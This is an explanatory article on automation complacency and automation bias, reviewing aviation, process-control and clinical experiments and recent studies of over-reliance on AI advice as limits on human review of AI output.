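# Automation bias and complacency as limits on human review of AI

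## Automation complacency and automation bias: definitions and founding experiments

Automation complacency and automation bias are two kinds of error people make when they work with a machine that is usually right. In automation complacency, a person supervising the machine stops checking it closely and misses its failures. In automation bias, a person acts on the machine's output without looking for other evidence. Psychologists have measured both since the early 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits. Their findings matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because many plans for using AI safely depend on a person reviewing its output.

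The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995 shows both patterns in practice. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on June 9 with 1,509 people aboard. The next evening it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs the voyage from the crew's testimony.

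About 52 minutes after departure, a cable connection to the antenna of the ship's GPS receiver separated, according to an NTSB letter on the case. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from heading and speed alone. The autopilot steered by that receiver, and its makers had not programmed it to detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. For more than 33 hours, the wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest of its planned track.

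During that time the officers plotted the ship's position every hour from the GPS. They treated a second radio navigation system, Loran-C, as a backup in case the GPS broke down. On the second evening the chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the object itself, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy. Later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several red lights off the port side. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing further. The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge among the probable causes, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on several cues that the ship was off course.

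### Definitions

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less often or less attentively than its real failure rate warrants, and therefore missing its failures. The term was used in accident reporting before anyone tested the idea in a laboratory. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which classifies aircraft incidents, included "complacency" as a category. According to Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, the system's coding manual attributed complacency to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". They also complained that the term remained poorly defined.

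*Automation bias* means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA in the 1990s, established the term. *Automation Bias* (1998), which they wrote with colleagues, describes people who use the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement" (a mental shortcut) for searching and thinking carefully themselves.

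Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong advice despite contradictory information, or without checking the other information available. A pharmacist who overlooks a dangerous drug combination because the software raised no alert makes an omission error. If the software recommends the wrong dose and the pharmacist changes a correct prescription to match without checking the patient's chart, that is a commission error.

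Complacency and automation bias differ mainly in the person's job. Complacency can arise when a person watches for breakdowns while a machine does the work. Automation bias can arise when a person uses advice from a *decision aid*, a system that gives alerts or recommends actions but leaves the decision to the person. On the Royal Majesty, the officers were complacent about the receiver that was steering the ship. The chief officer came closer to automation bias when he relied on the GPS position to identify a radar target as the buoy.

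Omission errors can count as either complacency or automation bias, because someone who waits for an alarm is both monitoring poorly and treating the absence of an alarm as information. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. Recent writing on AI uses the terms even more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies "automation bias" to any tendency to rely too much on an AI system. A clearer name for that broad sense is *over-reliance*, which means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy justifies.

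### Monitoring an automated process

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulation. Parasuraman and colleagues had described the main experiment, with 24 adults, a year earlier.

Participants did three tasks at once on a single screen. They did two by hand, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred and switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. A computer routine handled the third, which was to watch four gauges for malfunctions. Normally the routine detected a malfunction, showed a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it failed, and a green "OK" light stayed on while a pointer drifted away from its usual position. The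 participant then had ten seconds from the start of the malfunction to notice it and press the right key.

Participants completed four half-hour sessions, with 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. One group had automation of constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the group and 9 for the other half. For the second group, the reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

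Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, participants caught nearly all the failures whether reliability was constant or variable.

People with variable automation caught more than twice as many failures while doing the same three tasks, so workload alone does not explain the other group's 33% detection rate. Skill does not explain it either, because both groups had detected malfunctions at similar, high rates when they did all three tasks by hand in training. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result, reasoning that unchanging automation leads people to form an early, fixed view of how well it works.

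More surprisingly, there was no significant difference within the constant group. People whose automation missed 7 of 16 malfunctions were about as inattentive as people whose automation missed 2, so within this range, less reliable automation did not make people watch it more carefully. If those with the less reliable automation caught a third of the 7 malfunctions it missed, nearly 5 of every 16 went undetected. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not reach the level of the other group.

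Real equipment may run for months without a fault, so two failures in ten minutes is frequent by comparison. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a session. This is closer to supervising a reliable system, and it gives people no earlier failure to learn from. People who had other tasks to do at the same time were again worse at noticing the failure than people who only had to monitor, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

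### Following a decision aid

In the gauge experiments the machine did the job itself. Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, the final report of a research agreement with NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which the machine only advised. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999 under the title *Does automation bias decision-making?*

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a target centred with a joystick, which took most of their attention. They also had to respond to 100 events across the eight flights. Each waypoint on a map required one of two radio buttons, and each gauge that moved into a red zone required its own button. If all the gauges went red together, the correct response was a reset button.

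Half the students had only their instruments. The other half also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six events, which allowed for omission errors, and on another six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, which allowed for commission errors. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the correct policy in a conflict was clearly to follow the instruments.

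Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students using the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students working without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students using it followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Even so, the aided group responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with about 84 for the unaided group. Both results hold because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. The middle row of this table was calculated by subtraction from the published averages.

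| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid gave no alert or a wrong directive (12) | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All (100) | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid led to about 11 extra correct responses and about 6 extra errors. The number of extra errors may be somewhat overstated. The experimenters counted any response to the six unannounced events as a success, even a wrong one, and the unaided students received no directives, so they could not follow a wrong one. That is probably why they scored nearly 12 out of 12 on these two kinds of event but only 82% on the other 88 events.

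A comparison with the aid acting alone is more relevant to human review. The aid would have got 88 of the 100 events right if it had carried out its own directives. With a student making the decisions, the score was 88.67. The students responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 events where the aid failed, but wrongly to about five of the 88 where it was right, so their review added less than one correct response per hundred events. The count also treats all events as equal. When one wrong action can do far more harm than a routine omission, as with an engine shut down by mistake, a higher total of correct responses is not enough to show whether the aid made things safer.

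The aided students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94% on each of the two measures they had to estimate, so blind faith does not explain these errors. Students who believed that the aid gave more wrong directives did make fewer errors. But on average the students followed wrong directives about two times in three, although they expected the aid to be wrong nearly one time in five. Warning people that a system makes mistakes is evidently weak protection, since these students had heard the warning and accepted it.

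The experiment could not show whether students looked at the gauges and overruled them, or never looked. Skitka followed it with paper scenarios that presented both the computer's report and the gauge readings. In one, 70 students imagined an aircraft engine fire in which the computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time they were told how reliable each source was. They showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly went with the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and dismissing the readings. The inference is plausible but indirect, because students reading two percentages on a page don't have the workload of someone steering with a joystick.

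### Airline pilots and the false fire warning

Because students in a laboratory have little training and nothing at stake, Mosier and colleagues studied professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They also tested whether accountability makes pilots more careful. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.

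At one point the system that reports engine problems reported a fire that did not exist, while the other engine indications were normal. Before the flights the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, according to an account in the trade publication Aviation Today. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

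When explaining why they had shut down the engine, 67% of the pilots cited at least one confirming sign of fire that they remembered but that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it recurred in a later study with flight crews. Mosier argues that experience can work against a pilot here, because someone who knows what an engine fire looks like tends to see what they expect.

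The false memories make it hard to find out afterwards whether a check took place. When an investigator asks whether such a pilot verified the warning, the pilot may sincerely describe a check that never happened, and in detail. A record of what the pilot looked at is better evidence than the pilot's own account, and the same applies to anyone who signs off on an AI system's output.

The fire-warning test had no comparison group of pilots without the automated display, so it cannot show how many would have shut down the engine anyway. Mosier and two other colleagues had made such a comparison in an earlier simulator study, *Electronic checklists* (1992). Aviation Today reports that 75% of crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist.

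### Limits of the early experiments

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers without pilot training, working on artificial tasks for an hour or two. Wrong responses had no consequences for them, and the instructions in the 1993 experiment directed attention away from the automated task. These conditions could exaggerate inattention. The pilots' behaviour suggests that expertise does not remove the problem, but their flights were simulated and posed no danger, and a pilot might hesitate longer over a real engine.

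The machines in these studies also failed far more often than an airline would accept. The 1993 automation missed between 12.5% and 44% of malfunctions, and the 1999 aid failed on 12% of events. The results therefore probably overstate how well people monitor more reliable systems, since a failure every few minutes reminds them to stay alert. Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure study supports this. However, a person who rarely checks a system that almost never fails may be dividing their attention sensibly. Missing a failure would then not prove complacency, which by definition means checking less than the failure rate warrants.

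Students in the 1999 experiment could also have caught every wrong directive by glancing at gauges that were always right, always visible and quick to read. Reviewers of AI seldom have such a check. A doctor who reviews an AI system's reading of a scan, for example, must form a second judgment from the same image, which takes longer and may itself be wrong.

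## Why people miss a machine's errors, and what has been tried against it

Checking a machine takes attention that people who work with machines usually need for other tasks. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias largely to this competition for attention. They brought together experiments on monitoring and experiments on decision aids, which psychologists had mostly studied separately until then. Experts as well as novices made both kinds of error.

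### How attention moves away from the machine

Their model begins with *complacency potential*, a person's readiness to pay less attention to a particular machine. It depends on the person, the system and the situation. Some people are more inclined than others to trust technology. Some systems run for a long time without a fault, which gives people little reason to watch them. Some situations, such as steering while monitoring gauges, leave little attention to spare.

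When this readiness is high, people look at the underlying data less often, or look without thinking about what they see. This does no harm while the machine is right. When it fails, they miss the problem that the machine missed, or follow its wrong advice.

A reviewer's good record is weak evidence of careful checking. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 99 times out of 100. Telling that reviewer from a careful one requires waiting for the system to make an error, staging an error, or recording what the reviewer looks at.

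*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes two feedback loops through which the readiness also changes with experience. Each time the machine is right, people trust it more and put less effort into checking. Checking less does no harm as long as the machine keeps working, so the habit grows stronger. The opposite loop starts when people notice a failure, which lowers their trust and makes them check more. With a very reliable machine, people therefore get used to not checking and see few of the failures that would correct the habit.

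### Three ways to accept a wrong diagnosis

Someone who follows a machine's wrong advice may never have looked at the data that contradict it, may have looked without taking the data in, or may have understood the data and followed the advice anyway. The results of the 1999 flight experiment don't show which of these happened.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system ran by itself until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor in the oxygen supply. The student then had to identify the fault and order the right repair, while also recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared. Tank levels, gas flows and history graphs stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and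 then appeared for ten seconds. The computer logged every click, so the researchers knew which data each student had opened before acting.

Fourteen students diagnosed every fault by hand, while the other 42 had an aid that named the fault. The researchers told the second group that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid named 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

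Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to identify. Surprisingly, the click logs showed that 11 of the 18 had opened all the data they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that these 11 students had looked at the readings without taking them in. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who accepted the error spent no longer than usual. This is weak evidence on its own, since anyone who notices a contradiction will spend longer looking at it.

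A second experiment, with 88 students, tested the idea more directly. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, six of them without opening all the necessary data. The other five had opened all of it, but only one could report that it contradicted the diagnosis, and he could give no clear reason for ignoring the contradiction. Three of the remaining four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much lower than normal. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 could not recall everything they had checked.

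The three students reported what the machine's message would lead them to expect, as did the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there. So even a log of what a reviewer opened cannot prove that the reviewer took anything in.

It is uncertain how common looking without seeing is. The second experiment identified only four cases, and an earlier one from the same laboratory suggests that it accounts for a smaller share of errors. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) found that 74% of 23 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and that only a fifth of those had opened all the data that refuted it. The overall error rate ranged from 12.5% to 74% across the three experiments, although all used versions of the same simulation. The experiments show that each failure of checking happens, but they don't establish how often to expect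 it elsewhere.

Knowingly overruling the evidence seems to be the rarest of the three. Skitka's engine-fire scenario agrees with this, but two other scenarios complicate it a little. Students imagined driving a car with a possible engine fault, or supervising a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. Sometimes the computer recommended action while the gauges looked normal, and sometimes it was the other way round. The students tended to side with whichever source indicated a need to act. In the flight experiments, the aid was usually the source that recommended action, so people may have followed it partly because they preferred acting to waiting.

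### What a failure teaches

The experiment with 88 students also tested the feedback loops. Half of the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some then saw 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others saw 20.

Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail early accepted its final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Among those who worked through the longer session, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the data they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. Trust in the aid fell sharply among students who had seen it fail and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly even after it had.

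The evidence that error-free use makes people careless is weaker, and for now this is more an assumption of the model than a result. Students' trust in the aid did grow while it kept being right. But they did not open significantly less of the necessary data as the session went on, and those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than those who had seen 5. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a two-hour session may be too short to show the effect, since people in real jobs work with the same system for months or years.

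### Whether checking less is rational

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, objected that rarely checking a reliable machine may be sensible. An operator with many displays cannot watch them all at once, and should look most often at the ones that change quickly or matter most. Even an operator with the best possible plan will sometimes miss a fault that appears between looks. To call someone complacent, researchers would therefore have to show that the person looked less often than the best plan requires.

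Writing with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000, Moray also objected that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on safety investigations, quotes the passage.

For each fault in the life-support simulation, Manzey's group worked out which data a person needed to verify the diagnosis, then measured how much of it people opened. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, students opened on average 60% of the relevant data. In the 2012 study, participants opened 93.5% of a shorter list that contained only the strictly necessary data.

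This answers Moray only in part, because the standard has no place for the cost of checking. It counts everything a person needs in order to be certain, however long that takes. Moray's question was whether being certain is worth the effort. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *d* the chance that the check will reveal it, *L* the loss from an undetected error and *c* the cost of the check.

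In the life-support task, whether checking is worthwhile depends heavily on these values. A wrong repair order wastes at least the 60 seconds that the repair takes. Suppose that a check takes 10 seconds and always reveals an error. If only time matters, checking is worthwhile only when the aid is wrong more than once in six diagnoses. It was wrong once in 19 in the first experiment, so by this measure the students checked too much. But if a wrong repair is as bad as losing an hour, because a crew's air supply depends on it, checking is worthwhile whenever the aid is wrong more than once in 360 diagnoses. The students received a flat €70, and nobody told them how much an error mattered.

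They did seem to be saving effort. Over time they stopped opening data that were useful but not necessary, while still opening most of the necessary data. They also checked less completely when checks took more work. They opened 97.6% of the necessary data when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened.

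*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and applies the result to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constant and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than people in the other conditions, which seems to support the claim that they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

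Moray was therefore right that neither a missed failure nor an incomplete check proves complacency. His argument is a weaker defense of the students who opened all the data and took none of it in, because they spent time checking and gained no protection from it. It also doesn't settle what people owe to whoever gave them the job. The researchers had told these students to check every diagnosis. Skipping a check may have been a sensible use of their time, but it left the safeguard described in the instructions incomplete.

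### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Other critics doubted the concept itself. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that "complacency" is a folk label, an everyday word that sounds like an explanation. An investigator sees that an operator missed a failure, concludes that the operator was complacent, and then cites complacency as the cause. This reasoning is circular, no evidence could refute it, and it fits almost any accident.

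Experimenters reply that they can measure complacency separately from the error it is supposed to explain. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant data during nine earlier faults, when the aid was right, while students who caught the error had opened 89%. In the 2012 experiment, however, students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened about as much of the necessary data as those who rejected it. This is a problem for the theory, but it also shows that evidence can count against it, which Dekker and Hollnagel had denied.

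The answer works only where someone has recorded what people looked at. Accident investigators often have no such record, so the criticism still applies in those cases. The word can also hide other causes. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) draw on their study of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The software helped some readers with some cases but led some readers to make more errors on others. This increase in errors could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the software.

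Alberdi and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen without complacency. A tool designed to miss as little as possible usually raises more false alarms, and readers who spend time and effort dismissing them have less left for searching the rest of the image. Readers may also start to require stronger signs of disease before acting on an area the software has not marked. Telling readers to trust the software less would not reduce the time lost to false alarms.

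### Training, prompts and a second person

Skitka tested several obvious remedies on 144 students in the same kind of simulated flight as the 1999 experiment. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, in which a co-pilot helped with the monitoring while also solving multiplication problems. Some students were told that they could check the aid's directives against their instruments, and others were told that they had to. A third group was also told to check, and was given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

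The second crew member, the order to verify and the "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error. The explanation reduced commission errors but did not change omission errors. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students with the ordinary instructions.

A likely reason for the difference is that a directive gives people a definite moment to remember the lesson. When the aid gives no directive, they have no such moment and have to keep watching the instruments the whole time.

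The experiment had only 96 individuals and pairs spread over 12 combinations of conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The co-pilots also had their own work and were not independent checkers with time to look at everything. Even so, the result fits older research that Skitka cites on "social loafing", people's tendency to try less hard in a group. In one of those studies, people who shared the task of spotting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

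*Aircrews and automation bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, tested training about the bias and prompts to verify on airline crews in a simulator. Neither had any effect, and crews of two made the same kinds of error as pilots flying alone. The evidence that explaining the bias helps therefore comes from one experiment with students, in which errors fell from 3.84 to 2.59. That reduction is still worth having if it can be repeated. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is broadly consistent with these results if "prevent" means "eliminate".

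Letting people experience failures during training has worked better than only warning them. All the students in the study by Bahner and colleagues heard that the life-support aid could fail. Half of them also met two faults in training for which the aid raised no alarm, and were told whether they had noticed. During the test, these students looked at the system's data more often while everything seemed normal. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of them missed it too, compared with 80% of the students who had only heard the warning.

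Students who had practised with missing alarms still accepted the aid's later wrong diagnosis about as often as the other students did. In a companion study by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm had sounded. People seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail.

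The students who had only heard a warning also learned quickly once the aid had failed them. When the aid missed a second fault, 22% of them overlooked it too, close to the 18% in the trained group. The training had taught the same lesson at a time when a mistake did no damage. With only 23 students the exact percentages are unreliable, but the second life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports the same conclusion, and they recommend including real failures in training. Trainers can do this only for failures they already know about, and they would have to include each important kind.

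## Experiments on over-reliance on AI advice

Physicians who had taken a course on the weaknesses of AI still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. The advice came from ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which learns from vast amounts of text to produce fluent prose. Unlike a warning light, ChatGPT can give reasons for a wrong answer.

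Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and read ChatGPT's recommendation for each case. Half the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

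Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

This 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, because on the altered cases one group received bad advice and the other received good advice. No group worked without AI, so the two effects can't be separated. The missing help could be substantial. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians scored 7 to 10 points higher with an AI system than with conventional resources alone. That trial used different cases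 and clinicians, so its result can't simply be subtracted from the 14 points, but part of the gap probably reflects help that the physicians didn't get.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection, that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source. A referral letter with the same wrong diagnosis might have lowered the scores just as much. To show that physicians defer to machines in particular, the trial would have needed a group that received the same errors from a person. The objection is a good reason not to call the whole effect automation bias. But it doesn't show that human review of AI works, because physicians can miss an AI system's error even if they would also have missed the same error from a colleague.

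Experience gives only partial protection against bad AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. As in the ChatGPT trial, the comparison is between good and bad advice and does not show how the radiologists would have done alone.

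### How far advice moves an estimate

In both of those experiments the researchers chose the errors, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI system that made its own errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumor cells. The experts judged 20 images without AI, then judged them again two weeks later with the AI system's estimates shown. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

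With the system's help, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to about 12.0. But the researchers also found *negative consultations*, in which a person's correct first answer becomes wrong after they see wrong advice. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumor cells.

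By this standard, 38 of the 560 judgments, about 7%, were negative consultations. In another 29, correct advice turned a wrong first answer into a right one. Following the system's advice therefore caused slightly more errors than it fixed when participants judged whether a sample passed the threshold, even though it brought their estimates closer to the truth on average.

The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI system was right and those where the expert was already wrong. Neither kind of judgment could produce a negative consultation, so the rate among the remaining judgments must be higher. This difference in denominators also explains much of the apparent contrast with the mammogram study. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by about 37 percentage points on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, equivalent to about 9 extra errors per 100 mammograms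 overall.

However, some of the 38 reversals may have been unrelated to the advice. People who estimate the same image twice often give two different numbers, and an estimate near the 25% cutoff can easily move to the other side. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so they could not subtract these chance reversals.

A finer measure, *weight of advice*, records how far a person moves toward the advice:

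weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a pathologist first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 45%, the weight is (45 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. The experts' average was 0.51 on a version of this measure limited to between 0 and 1. In earlier research on advice, people typically moved about 30% of the way.

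Giving advice a weight of 0.5 is sensible when it is independent of the person's own estimate and equally good, so that weight alone does not show over-reliance. The danger is giving bad advice nearly as much weight as good advice. The experts gave less weight to the system's poorer estimates, but they still moved toward them.

Even a partial move toward the AI's estimate can reverse a decision. Suppose the true value and the expert's first estimate are both 20%, and the AI's estimate is 40%. An expert who gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.2 ends at 24%, on the correct side of the threshold, but one who treats it as equal to their own, with a weight of 0.5, ends at 30%, on the wrong side.

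To test the effect of time pressure, the researchers gave the experts a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown. There were 19 negative consultations in each condition, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. The rise in error is only suggestive, because each average comes from just 19 widely scattered errors. A countdown also imperfectly simulates the pressure of a hospital's backlog. Experts with more years of experience relied on the system less.

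### Wrong advice, right advice and the military cadets

People can also rely on a machine too little. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a system's advice when it is right or more accurate than one's own judgment. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite failures. Both can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification.

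Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After they answered, an adviser gave an opinion, and then they could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was right.

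The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They also paid more attention to the adviser's testing, switching in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not. The public switched at almost the same rate either way, 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in trials that paired the easier images with an AI adviser, where participants could check the advice against what they saw. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

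This experiment included a human adviser, which the ChatGPT trial lacked. Cadets switched in 6.5% of cases with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. Members of the public switched in 12.1% of cases with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. Neither difference was statistically significant, which fits the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. But the public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 people, who switched significantly more often with AI advice than with human advice.

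Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from an adviser of uncertain quality. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images are a rough measure of skill.

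The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but experience with chatbots could affect how people respond to the advice.

The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. The paper reports it in about 45% of trials in both groups, far more often than automation bias. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so a 45% rate would mean that people rejected correct advice nearly nine times out of ten. The number of trials suggests that the figure includes people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. If so, it is a poor measure of how often people reject good advice.

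### The effort of disagreeing

Checking takes effort, and reporting an error can take more. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. They saw the original table and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half also had to type in the right value for each figure they marked as incorrect.

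Workers who had to type a correction objected less often. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, compared with 66% for the others). A statistical model that adjusted for other factors found no difference in accuracy. Requiring extra work only from people who object therefore does harm if missing an error is much worse than questioning a correct answer.

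An accuracy of 66% or 68% is also unimpressive, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong and a worker who rejected all seven would have scored 57%. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, although the students in the life-support simulation had become more careful after an early failure. Workers with a more negative view of AI were more accurate because they let fewer errors through.

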